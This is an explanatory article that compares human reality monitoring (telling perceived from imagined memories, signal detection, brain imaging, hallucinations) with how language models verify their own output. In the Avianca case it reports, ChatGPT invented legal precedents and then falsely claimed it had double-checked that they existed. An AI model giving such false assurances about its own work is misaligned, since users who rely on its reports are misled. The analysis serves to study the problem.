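# What reality monitoring research suggests about self-verification in generative models

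## Background: reality monitoring, generative models and self-verification

Reality monitoring is the set of processes by which people decide whether mental content, such as a memory or an image, came from the outside world or from their own mind. Psychologists have studied it mostly in memory. For example, someone lying in bed may have a mental image of their hand turning the key in the front door but be unable to tell whether they locked the door this evening or only imagined doing so. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) explain in *Monitoring what is real* that people infer a memory's source from what it contains, because memories carry no label identifying where they came from. Psychologists have developed this idea into the source monitoring framework.

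Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make a related mistake. In early 2023, a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents to use in a suit against the airline Avianca. ChatGPT supplied several decisions that no court had issued, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers and described how it happened. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it answered yes. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT apologized and replied that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist" and was available on two legal databases, according to the transcript in the AI Incident Database. These later answers were based on a case that ChatGPT had invented earlier in the exchange.

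Newer models do this too, though it is harder to determine how often. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran three-turn conversations with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and instructed them to cite sources for factual claims. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared in later turns. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. Repetition alone doesn't prove that, since a model that has learned a wrong association could produce the same bad reference independently each time. But the share of unsupported claims also rose from turn to turn in the tasks that required citations. It fell in coding, where later questions tended to be narrower.

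People and conversational systems can both treat something they generated themselves as a fact received from outside. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) warn that a conversational model that loses track of where information came from may cite its own inventions as things the user said, or fail to update when the user corrects it.

Reality monitoring is the ability to distinguish memories of things a person perceived from memories of things they thought or imagined. It is one part of source monitoring, the ability to attribute a memory to its origin. Source monitoring also includes remembering which of two friends told a story, where both possible sources are external, and remembering whether you made a remark aloud or only thought it, where both are internal.

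### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the context window, a stretch of text with some maximum length. In a chat the window holds the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. From this text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the computation again. For a context $c$, the probability of a reply $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is therefore a product of single steps:

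$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text so far ends with "The court decided Varghese in". The model gives most of the probability to years, perhaps 0.3 to 2019 and 0.2 to 2017, and almost none to "banana". The software draws 2019. That date becomes part of the context, just as a correct date would, and every later token depends on it.

Training adjusts these probabilities until they approximate the patterns in a very large body of text. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore calls false output a natural result of the design in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), because the same statistical prediction produces both accurate and inaccurate sentences. The basic loop has no step that compares a sentence with the world, but developers can add one, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine.

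Unlike the person in bed, a model has something like a written record of who produced what, because chat software adds markers to the context that show where each speaker's turn begins. Whether the model uses that record is an empirical question.

### Generators, critics and verifiers

A generator is a process that produces content, and a critic is a process that judges that content and can reject it. A model might have an internal signal that is reliably lower when it is making things up, but it has no critic unless some process uses that signal to withhold or change the answer.

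A verifier is a model or program that judges candidate answers, whether or not it also produces them. Examples include a set of software tests and a language model that grades another model's essays. In self-verification, a model judges the correctness of its own output. Schwartz's question to ChatGPT was a crude attempt at this. Researchers who make more careful attempts hope that recognising a right answer may be easier than producing one. The difference between the two abilities is called the generation-verification gap.

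### Three checks

"Is Varghese a real case" runs together three questions that it pays to keep apart.

The origin check determines whether the model produced the content itself. ChatGPT had produced Varghese, and a sound origin check would have shown that no document in the conversation contained the case. The plausibility check determines whether the content could be true. Varghese was passably plausible, with a docket number, a citation in the right format and the names of three real federal judges, although one of them belonged to a different appeals court. A closer reading would have shown that it was implausible, because the opinion starts with a woman suing over a wrongful death and then switches to a man whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The truth check determines whether the content is true, which required looking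 outside the text. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and the printed citation leads to a different case.

Schwartz had begun the truth check. He searched for the full decision and couldn't find it, but he explained the failure away by supposing that the decision might be unpublished or hard to access, and he accepted the case because it seemed plausible.

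Passing one check is weak evidence of passing the others. A person who remembers a daydream about locking the door as a daydream has identified its origin correctly, but the door may still be open. Readers remember the plots of novels, which came from an outside source but never happened. *Memory of Fictional Information* examines this kind of case. A mammal that lays eggs sounds implausible, but such mammals exist.

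For language models, checking where a statement came from is a particularly poor substitute for checking whether it is true, because a model generates its true statements as well as its false ones. The fact that a model wrote "Paris is the capital of France" is no reason to doubt it. It would be more useful to ask which text, if any, the statement comes from, but a model can get this wrong too. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to cite a source. It invented a paper, complete with a summary. Berberette and colleagues compare this to source amnesia, in which people remember a piece of information but not where they got it. The comparison is loose, since a person with source amnesia need not make up a source.

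### Measuring how well a judge tells things apart

Raw accuracy is a bad measure of any of these checks. A person who answers "I heard it" to every question gets all the heard words right, even if they can't tell which words they heard. Signal detection theory deals with this by measuring separately how well a judge distinguishes two things and how strongly the judge favours one answer.

Garrison and colleagues used a typical memory task. Participants received some word pairs whole, such as "Laurel and Hardy", and had to complete others in their heads from "Laurel and ...". Later they had to report whether they had perceived the second word or imagined it. Take a simplified version with 100 words of each kind and invented results:

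| | Answers "heard" | Answers "imagined" |
|---|---|---|
| Person heard the word | 84 (hits) | 16 (misses) |
| Person imagined the word | 31 (false alarms) | 69 (correct rejections) |

The hit rate $H$ is 0.84 and the false alarm rate $F$ is 0.31. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", and the criterion $c$ are then:

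$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \approx 1.49 \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)] \approx -0.25$$

A d' of zero means the judge can't tell the sources apart. The negative criterion means this person leans towards answering "heard". Psychologists call this an externalising bias, a tendency to credit one's own productions to an outside source. Someone with 69 hits and 16 false alarms would have the same d' but a criterion of +0.25, so they would be equally able to tell the sources apart but would lean the other way. The sign of the criterion depends on which answer counts as "yes". Ranjan and colleagues, who apply these measures to language models, count "I generated it" as "yes", so a negative criterion in their work means a lean towards claiming the word.

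The same arithmetic also applies to confidence. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) defines metacognitive sensitivity as how well someone's confidence separates their own correct answers from their wrong ones. The person in the table gave 153 correct answers and 47 wrong ones. Suppose they felt sure about 107 of the correct answers (70%) and 14 of the wrong ones (30%). A common summary of this sensitivity is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, or type 2 AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.70, compared with 0.5 for confidence unrelated to correctness.

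People appear better at judging their own accuracy on easy tasks, so a high score may reflect the task more than self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau favour meta-d', the d' that a judge with ideal use of confidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence behind the decisions was not used in the confidence ratings.

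Calibration is different from sensitivity. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a model can have either property without the other. If a model assigned 20% to every right answer and 10% to every wrong one, it would be perfectly sensitive but badly calibrated. A model that was right 70% of the time and assigned 70% to every answer would be well calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find its errors. Poor sensitivity is much worse for self-verification, because a user can learn to reinterpret distorted scores but can't recover information they don't contain.

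### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Most people call a model's made-up answers hallucinations, but many authors object to the term. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a language model has no sensory experiences and so can't mistake one for reality. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for a false statement that a person makes without meaning to deceive or realising that it has no basis. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023), a post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, adds that the loose use of "hallucination" stigmatises people who have hallucinations. NIST has adopted "confabulation" as its official term. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*,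 also use it for text models, but think "hallucination" fits speech recognition better, where a program may depart from a sound signal by transcribing words that nobody spoke.

The replacement term, "confabulation", has its own problems. NIST notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to machines, and this seems to apply equally to "confabulation", which is a diagnosis from neurology. People also use the term differently. NIST's definition covers any false content that a system presents confidently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong one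 on the next. An error that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time is not a confabulation in this narrower sense. A method that looks for disagreement among repeated answers will catch the sotorasib error but miss the repeated one.

### Three possible answers

De Boer and colleagues come close to saying that generative models have no equivalent of reality monitoring. They write that language models lack intrinsic monitoring of their own thinking, so accuracy depends on the user, on retrieved documents or on a second model. They acknowledge some rudimentary self-monitoring in GPT-4 and GPT-5, but consider it limited and highly dependent on the prompt. The token-by-token loop supports their view less than it appears to, because a network could estimate how reliable its prediction is while computing the next token, without a separate, identifiable component for doing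 so.

Another answer is that models carry usable signals about their own errors but often fail to act on them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this line of work back to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues found that models could assign well-calibrated scores to answers on multiple-choice questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about (a rank correlation of 0.80). Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer questions about wholly invented artworks and papers more often than questions about obscure real ones, where they tended to guess. But according to the survey, results vary with the task and with how researchers elicit confidence, and models asked to state their confidence in words mostly overstate it.

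The comparison with brains may mislead. De Boer and colleagues hold that human and machine confabulation are alike in behaviour, since both fill gaps and tend towards coherence, but that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. People need reality monitoring because their memories aren't labelled by source, whereas a model can often reread the transcript. When Ranjan and colleagues asked six models about a word immediately after the models had produced it, all six recognised it as their own every time. The researchers attributed this to the word still being in the context, so the perfect score shows very little about self-knowledge.

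This last view is compatible with either of the others. Someone could hold that models contain good error signals and that nothing about human memory explains them. The dispute over whether models have a critic is more direct. It depends on whether a signal inside the model ever stops a false answer without a user or a second program to read it.

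## How people judge whether a memory was perceived or imagined

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published the standard account of reality monitoring in 1981. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended it to other questions about the origin of memories, including those raised by eyewitness errors and cryptomnesia, in which people mistake someone else's idea for a new one of their own.

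In their account, people infer where a memory came from using four kinds of evidence: sensory detail (how something looked, sounded or felt), context (where and when it happened), meaning (including the emotions that go with the memory), and what psychologists call "cognitive operations", which are traces of the mental work that produced the content, such as searching for a word or building up an image. Garrison and colleagues explain that memories of real events tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of mental work. In *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring*, Simons, Garrison and Johnson quote people giving both kinds of reason: "I can remember what the dentist's office looked like" for thinking a memory is real, and "I had a very specific reason for making the association" for thinking it began as a thought.

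These differences hold only on average, but they are large enough to be useful. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, found that college students could tell self-generated memories from external ones more easily than they could tell two external sources apart. The reason may be that thinking of something leaves a kind of evidence that hearing it doesn't.

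### One judgment, step by step

Take the person in bed who wonders whether they locked the front door. The question brings some features to mind: an image of a hand turning the key, perhaps the cold of the metal, perhaps the thought "I mustn't forget to lock up". The person then makes a fast judgment, usually without noticing, by weighing these features together. A simple way to write this is

$$E = w_s S + w_c C - w_o O$$

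where $S$ is the amount of sensory detail, $C$ the amount of context, $O$ the strength of any traces of mental work, and each $w$ the weight that the person gives to that feature. If $E$ is above some criterion $k$, the memory seems real. This is only a sketch, and people may instead compare the memory with similar ones from the past. But it shows several ways for an imagined event to pass as a real one.

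People can mistake an imagined event for a perceived one when the image is vivid, which raises $S$. Garrison and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. The same mistake can happen when imagining takes little effort, which leaves $O$ low. A person with a low $k$ will also accept weak evidence that something happened. Judging whether the door was locked is especially hard because the person has locked it on hundreds of other evenings, and real details from those evenings can get mixed into tonight's image.

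People can also judge a memory more slowly, by reasoning about it. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town. People can also use outside evidence, such as a train ticket that confirms a journey. According to the entry, people usually reason like this only when a mistake would have serious consequences, and otherwise rely on the fast judgment.

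The slower judgment uses a memory's plausibility as evidence of where it came from. In the example from *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, a person decides that they imagined a flying pig because they know pigs can't fly. This works well for strange imagined events but not for ordinary ones. The person in bed would normally have locked the door, so a memory of locking it seems plausible even if they only imagined it.

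### Seeing, hearing, thinking and speaking

Garrison and colleagues tested this account by giving 45 adults their task of 288 familiar word pairs. In each of eight blocks, participants studied 24 pairs and had to complete half of them. They then saw or heard the first word of each pair, mixed with 12 new words, and said whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or not studied the pair. The researchers presented some blocks on a screen and others through headphones. They asked participants to say the completed pairs aloud in some blocks and only think them in others.

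Words that people supply in inner speech have something like a sound. If people judge origin by sensory detail, they should find it harder to tell these words apart from words they heard than from words they read. Participants were indeed much less accurate about the origin of imagined words in the headphone blocks than in the screen blocks (d = 1.11), while the difference for perceived words was negligible (d = 0.10). Weaker memory may explain part of this effect, because participants recognised the pairs they had completed less well with headphones than on screen. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because even with headphones they recognised completed pairs slightly better than pairs they had heard whole.

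Speaking also improved accuracy (F(1,44) = 22.4, p < .001). The reason isn't obvious, since participants spoke both kinds of pair and so had a memory of their own voice either way. Garrison and colleagues suggest that planning to say a word you have just thought of takes more mental work than repeating one you have just been given, which would make the two easier to tell apart later. But Bentall, Baker and Havers's *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (1991) cites Johnson, Taylor and Raye's *Fact and fantasy* (1977) for the opposite result, that people confuse what they produced themselves with outside events more often after saying it aloud than after only thinking it.

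Participants' mistakes also showed an externalising bias. They could misjudge an imagined word as "perceived" or "new", and a perceived word as "imagined" or "new". "Perceived" made up a larger share of the errors on imagined words than "imagined" did of the errors on perceived words (F(1,32) = 21.6, p < .001). Neither headphones nor speaking changed this bias much.

The measure may exaggerate the bias. Participants recognised completed pairs better, so they rarely called them new, and that alone raises the share of errors in which they answered "perceived". But the bias also appeared when the researchers compared errors across all 45 participants, including 12 left out of the main analysis because they made no errors in at least one condition.

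### Why effort helps and ease misleads

Bentall and colleagues varied how hard people had to think, using a procedure that Johnson and her colleagues published in 1981. An experimenter read out 16 clues for participants to answer, mixed with 16 ready-made examples for them to repeat, such as "a country: Norway". Half of the clues were easy ("a type of dwelling beginning with H") and half were hard ("a fruit beginning with T"). A week later, participants took a surprise test in which they labelled each word "mine", "given" or "new".

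The 22 healthy adults in the study correctly identified 81% of their hard answers as their own, but only 61% of their easy ones. They misattributed 8% of their hard answers and 26% of their easy ones to the experimenter. For the experimenter's words, accuracy differed little between typical and unusual examples (52% and 47%). This would be expected if people use the effort of searching as a cue, since participants didn't have to search for the experimenter's words.

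In an experiment, a participant might hear the experimenter say "tomato" or think of the word themselves. The word is the same either way, so someone who saw only the word list would have almost no way to tell which words came from which source. But the participant may remember having to search for a fruit beginning with T. People therefore judge where a remembered word came from by how they produced it as well as by the word itself.

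People also treat not remembering any effort as evidence of where a word came from. The healthy adults had neither heard nor produced the new words in the first session, but they called 22% of them "given" and only 3% "mine". Johnson and her colleagues call this the "it had to be you" effect. People assume they would remember thinking of a word, so when a word seems familiar and they have no such memory, they conclude that it came from someone else. This rule is sensible, but it fails for words that came to them too easily to leave a memory of the effort.

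Someone who reads "bed", "rest" and "dream" may think of "sleep" without effort and later believe that it was on the list. Psychologists use such lists, called Deese-Roediger-McDermott lists, to produce false memories. The error arises partly because the related word comes to mind easily, and partly because the items on the list can lend their own detail to the imagined one. In three studies, Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it looked like, or was related in meaning to, an object they had seen. The error rate also rose with the number of seen objects that the imagined one resembled. For example, someone who had seen a magnifying glass, a hand mirror and a table-tennis bat might remember seeing a lollipop they had only pictured.

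In *Reality Monitoring and Metacognitive Judgments in a False Memory Paradigm* (2024), Saurabh Ranjan and Brian Odegaard ran the word-pair task with related pairs drawn from 36 of these false-memory lists. They asked people to judge each word's source and rate their confidence. According to Ranjan and colleagues, who later gave the same materials to language models, participants showed an externalising bias, and their confidence was most informative for perceived words. For imagined words, they were as confident when wrong as when right.

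That confidence result means that asking people how sure they are won't reveal when they have credited their own thought to an outside source. This makes sense if the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence in it. An imagined word that came easily and seems familiar looks like a perceived word, so the person has no reason to doubt it. People may be able to improve with training, though. *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2024), a conference abstract, reports that feedback on accuracy, compared with feedback on speed, improved both people's attributions of imagined memories and their confidence judgments about them.

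### The anterior prefrontal cortex

Brain scans link these judgments to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In the studies that Simons and colleagues review, the middle part of this region responded differently when people recalled something they had generated, such as the word "eggs" after "bacon and", than when they recalled something external, such as where on a screen a word had appeared. The difference held for words, faces and objects. It also held whichever kind of memory was harder to retrieve, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain it. People with less activity there were more likely to claim they had seen things they had only imagined.

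Reality monitoring also seems to vary with brain anatomy. The paracingulate sulcus, a fold in this part of the brain, is prominent in roughly half the population. Healthy adults who lacked it on both sides were less accurate at reality monitoring than those with a prominent fold on at least one side. Damage to the frontal lobes often leaves people able to recognise an item but badly impaired at recalling where it came from. Evidence from brain damage is stronger support for the frontal lobes being necessary for source memory, because it doesn't depend on a correlation among healthy people, but it is less specific about which part is involved.

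Researchers disagree about what the anterior region contributes. Simons and colleagues list several possibilities: it might represent the traces of mental work, process information about oneself, or shift attention between thoughts and the outside world. In *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality Monitoring Task*, Kensinger and Schacter (2006) found that activity in areas associated with thinking about oneself, including the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, accompanied decisions that an item had not been presented. This fits the idea of self-related processing, but it doesn't rule out the first possibility, because someone who recalls having thought of a word is also recalling mental work.

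The medial prefrontal cortex may also matter when people first form a memory. *Beta-band activity in medial prefrontal cortex predicts source memory encoding and retrieval* links one rhythm of brain activity in this region to accuracy both when people form a memory and when they retrieve it, though the sample was only 15 people.

### Hallucinations and the externalising bias

People can mistake a remembered thought for something they heard, and people who hear voices may be making a similar mistake about their inner speech as it happens. Bentall and colleagues tested this by giving their easy and hard clues to two groups of patients as well as the healthy adults. The patients were 22 people with schizophrenia who were hearing voices at the time and 16 people with delusions who had no known history of hallucinations. The table shows the average share of words that each group misattributed.

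| Group | Own hard answers called "given" | Own easy answers called "given" | Experimenter's easy words called "mine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who hallucinate | 26% | 31% | 18% |
| Patients with delusions only | 10% | 26% | 8% |
| Healthy adults | 8% | 26% | 9% |

The groups differed most on the hard answers. The two comparison groups rarely credited these to the experimenter, but the patients who hallucinated did so almost as often as they did for easy answers. The two groups of patients didn't differ in overall accuracy, so Bentall and colleagues argue that the errors reflect a bias towards external sources rather than a general cognitive impairment.

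Patients who hallucinate claimed more of their hard answers as their own than their easy ones (49% and 38%), so they seem to have made some use of effort as a cue. A bias towards external sources can't fully explain their results, because it should have made them claim fewer of the experimenter's words than the other groups did. They claimed 18% of the experimenter's easy words, about twice the other groups' rate.

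Simons and colleagues surveyed 20 studies of reality monitoring in schizophrenia, with 700 patients and 505 controls, and 19 of them found that patients were impaired. Only four found the impairment alongside intact recognition of the items, so a more general memory problem may contribute to many of the other results. The evidence on hallucinations is more consistent, though it comes from fewer studies. All five that measured the externalising bias in patients with and without hallucinations found it stronger in those who hallucinated.

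If a weakness in reality monitoring causes hallucinations, it should also appear in healthy people who sometimes hear voices. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues found no such weakness in *Testing continuum models of psychosis* (2017). They gave 677 adults a questionnaire about experiences such as hearing a voice when nobody was there, then tested 25 people from the top quarter of scores and 22 from the bottom quarter. The groups were almost equally good at telling perceived words from imagined ones (84% and 85% correct) and at remembering who had spoken (93% and 92%). Both groups showed an externalising bias, which was not reliably stronger in the high scorers.

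In a second experiment, the researchers asked 124 people to remember whether they had said words aloud or silently. Questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to performance (a correlation of -0.11 with d'). The researchers argue that the effects were too small for sample size to explain the null results. That is fair for large deficits, but the first experiment had 47 people and could easily have missed a true gap of around five percentage points. An earlier study by Larøi and colleagues (2004) found that students prone to hallucinations more often attributed their own words to the experimenter, although its questionnaire included items only loosely related to hallucinations, such as sensations of floating.

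The healthy volunteers may also have been the wrong people to test. Their experiences tend to be rare and brief, unlike the voices that patients hear, so the same weakness might still contribute to more severe hallucinations. The task also concerns a memory, while a hallucination happens in the present, so using the task to explain hallucinations assumes that people use some of the same processes for both.

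Simons and colleagues think hallucinations probably have more than one cause. Spontaneous activity in the auditory cortex could produce inner speech so intense or unusual that even a person with good reality monitoring would mistake it for a real voice. In schizophrenia, such activity might combine with weak monitoring. This would also explain why some older adults, and healthy people without a paracingulate sulcus, do worse on reality monitoring tasks but don't appear to hallucinate. Their thoughts may rarely be vivid enough to be mistaken for a voice.

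## How the brain separates imagining from seeing

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to look at a spot on a wall and imagine an object there, such as a tomato. Without telling them, she projected a faint picture of the same object onto the spot. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, write that none of the participants noticed the real picture, and that they made remarks such as "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". In this mistake, called the Perky effect, people take something they are seeing for something they are imagining, which is the reverse of misremembering an imagined word as a heard one. Perky's participants made the mistake while looking at the picture, so memory had little to do with it.

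Later researchers had trouble replicating this result. Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined?* (2023) attributes some of the failures to repeated trials, because people change their answers once they know what an experimenter is testing. They also start looking for real pictures once they learn that some may appear. Dijkstra and Fleming found that reports of the effect declined over the years and eventually reversed.

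Other studies found that imagining something makes real things harder to see, which is a weaker claim than Perky's. Segal and Fusella used signal detection methods and found that mental imagery lowered people's sensitivity, especially when the imagined and real stimuli belonged to the same sense (Gershman, 2019, *The Generative Adversarial Brain*). The review *Imagery* distinguishes this interference from confusion, since mental images can raise the threshold for seeing something even when nobody could mistake the image for it.

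### The reality threshold

The brain has to distinguish imagining from seeing because it uses much of the same machinery for both. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, give the example of imagining whether a couch will fit through a door. The answer depends on what the brain has learned from seeing objects move and turn. A second visual system for imagining would have to duplicate that knowledge, so it is more efficient to run the simulation in the first one. But activity in the visual system could then come from either the eyes or the imagination.

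Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models of how people tell whether they are seeing something or imagining it. Let $X$ be the strength of the signal from the eyes, $V$ the strength of the imagery, and $\alpha$ the weight on the signal from the eyes. A person judges something to be real if the percept $P$ is above a threshold $T$.

- If the brain keeps the two sources separate, then $P = X$, and imagining a pattern has no effect on whether a person judges it real.
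- If the brain explains away whatever it meant to imagine, as the Perky effect suggests, then $P = \alpha X - V$. Imagining a pattern makes a real one harder to notice.
- If the two signals mix, then $P = V + \alpha X$. Imagining a pattern makes people more likely to judge it real, and a real pattern makes their imagery seem more vivid, because both judgments draw on the same sum.

Dijkstra and Fleming's results favoured the third model. In their simulations, a faint pattern adds 1 to the signal on average, and the threshold is 2.5. The table applies the model to four invented cases, with $\alpha = 1$.

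| Imagery $V$ | Signal from the eyes $X$ | Sum | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (vivid) | 0 (blank screen) | 2.8 | "Real", wrongly |
| 1.8 (weak) | 1.0 (faint pattern) | 2.8 | "Real", correctly |
| 1.8 (weak) | 0 (blank screen) | 1.8 | "Imagined", correctly |
| 1.2 (very weak) | 1.0 (faint pattern) | 2.2 | "Imagined", wrongly |

The first two cases have the same sum, so the person can't tell them apart. The last case is the mistake Perky's participants made.

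Both signals vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 in the simulations. Someone whose imagery averages 1.5 would answer "real" on 24% of trials with a blank screen and 50% of trials with a faint pattern. Someone whose imagery averages 3 would do so on 64% and 86% of those trials, respectively. Both people have the same d' (0.71), but vivid imagery makes the second person more likely to answer "real".

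### One trial per person

Dijkstra and Fleming avoided the problem of repeated trials by asking each person only once whether something real had appeared. They recruited 400 people online and had them imagine a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes tilted left or right, while watching flickering visual noise. Participants did this ten times, rating the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5 each time. On the tenth trial, a real grating slowly emerged from the noise until it was just visible, with either the tilt the person was imagining or the opposite one. After the last vividness rating, the researchers asked whether there had been a real grating on the screen.

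After exclusions, mostly of people who couldn't reliably tell the faint gratings apart, 272 participants remained. Of those who had imagined the same tilt, 41% judged the grating real, compared with 25% of those who had imagined the opposite tilt. In the same-tilt group, people who answered "real" had rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12, versus 2.16 for those who answered "imagined"). The Perky model predicts the reverse of both results.

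The gap between 41% and 25% may be somewhat inflated because the researchers also excluded 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. In the opposite-tilt group, the wrong tilt was the one people were imagining, so some of those excluded may have mistaken their own image for a real grating. Counting them would raise the 25%. However, the mixing model also predicts that mistake, and the difference in vividness within the same-tilt group doesn't depend on comparing the two groups.

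Participants might also have mistakenly rated the vividness of the real grating instead of the imagined one. To rule this out, Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and no real grating. About 40 people reported one anyway, and they had rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (2.80 against 2.29).

Those 40 people are only about 12% of the sample. With the threshold at 2.5, which is also the average vividness in the simulations, the equations imply that an average person would mistake a blank screen for a real grating half the time. The model is therefore better at predicting who makes this error than how often people make it. A higher threshold would lower the predicted rate.

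A single threshold for everyone also fails to explain one of the results. In the first experiment's same-tilt group, people who wrongly judged the real grating to be imagined had reported more vivid imagery on the nine earlier trials than people who correctly judged it real (2.48 against 2.11). If everyone had the same threshold, people with more vivid imagery should have been more likely to cross it. Perhaps people who are used to vivid imagery need a stronger signal before they accept something as real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest only that vivid imagery makes it harder to find a threshold that separates imagined from real signals well.

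Dijkstra and Fleming think the threshold changes with circumstances, which could explain Perky's result. In 1910 few people would have suspected a hidden projector, so her participants may have needed much stronger evidence to conclude that a picture was real. This explanation is plausible but hard to test now. They also consider the possibility that Perky's finding was a false positive from a small sample.

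### A signal in the fusiform gyrus

If people judge reality by a combined signal, some part of the brain should carry it. Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, looked for it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain* describes the task. Twenty-six people in the scanner looked for faint diagonal lines in visual noise. The lines were there half the time. Participants also imagined lines, either in the same direction as the ones they were looking for or at right angles to them, and rated how vivid the imagined lines were.

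People who imagined the lines they were looking for reported seeing them more often, even when the screen showed only noise. Real lines also made matching imagery seem more vivid, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. The mixing model predicts both effects.

The combined signal appeared in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge of the brain that helps people recognise objects and faces. Activity there reflected the strength of imagery and perception together, and it was higher when participants said they had seen lines, whether or not the lines were real. It also predicted mistakes trial by trial. This trial-by-trial link is stronger evidence than a comparison between people, because it can't be due to some participants having more vivid imagery than others.

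Activity in the anterior insula, a region further forward in the brain, rose with activity in the fusiform gyrus. The insula was part of a frontal network whose activity matched the yes-or-no answer. The researchers think the insula compares the signal from the fusiform gyrus with the threshold. Dijkstra and Fleming had already found hints of this in 2023, when they reanalysed scans of 35 people. The anterior insula and two frontal areas tracked both how vividly people imagined things and how clearly they saw them. A program trained to tell high from low levels of one could also do so for the other, but with only 52% to 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

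These correlations don't establish what causes what. Live Science notes that the mechanism linking the two areas is still unclear. Some of the activity in the fusiform gyrus might result from the decision that the lines are real, rather than lead to it. Dijkstra's group plans to test for causation by stimulating the fusiform gyrus and checking whether things then seem more or less real, though this experiment is technically very difficult.

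The role of the insula is especially uncertain. In the deepfake study *When fakes feel real*, activity in the anterior insula was lower when people judged a picture of a face to be more real. This doesn't contradict the threshold model, because participants were judging whether pictures were fake, and they saw every picture rather than imagining it. But it means that activity in the insula can't simply indicate that something is real.

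Dijkstra also says the simple stimuli are a limitation. Thomas Pace, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the study, adds that in real experiences several senses usually agree and events unfold in a sensible order, and the task left out both kinds of evidence. Richer imagery may also depend less on sensory areas. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) describes a scanning study in which imagination seemed to arise at later stages of processing, where the brain represents whole scenes, words and ideas.

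### From faint stripes to hallucinations

Under the threshold model, hallucinations could arise because imagery produces too strong a signal or because the threshold is too low. Dijkstra leans towards the second explanation for schizophrenia, because researchers have linked the illness to abnormalities in the prefrontal cortex and anterior insula.

But misjudging a faint pattern is very different from a full hallucination. The participants were searching for one pattern in noise, and on many trials they must have been close to guessing. Someone who hallucinates a stranger in the kitchen sees a detailed figure that they weren't looking for or trying to imagine. The model could account for such cases if internal activity can become strong enough, but an experiment with faint stripes can't show that it does.

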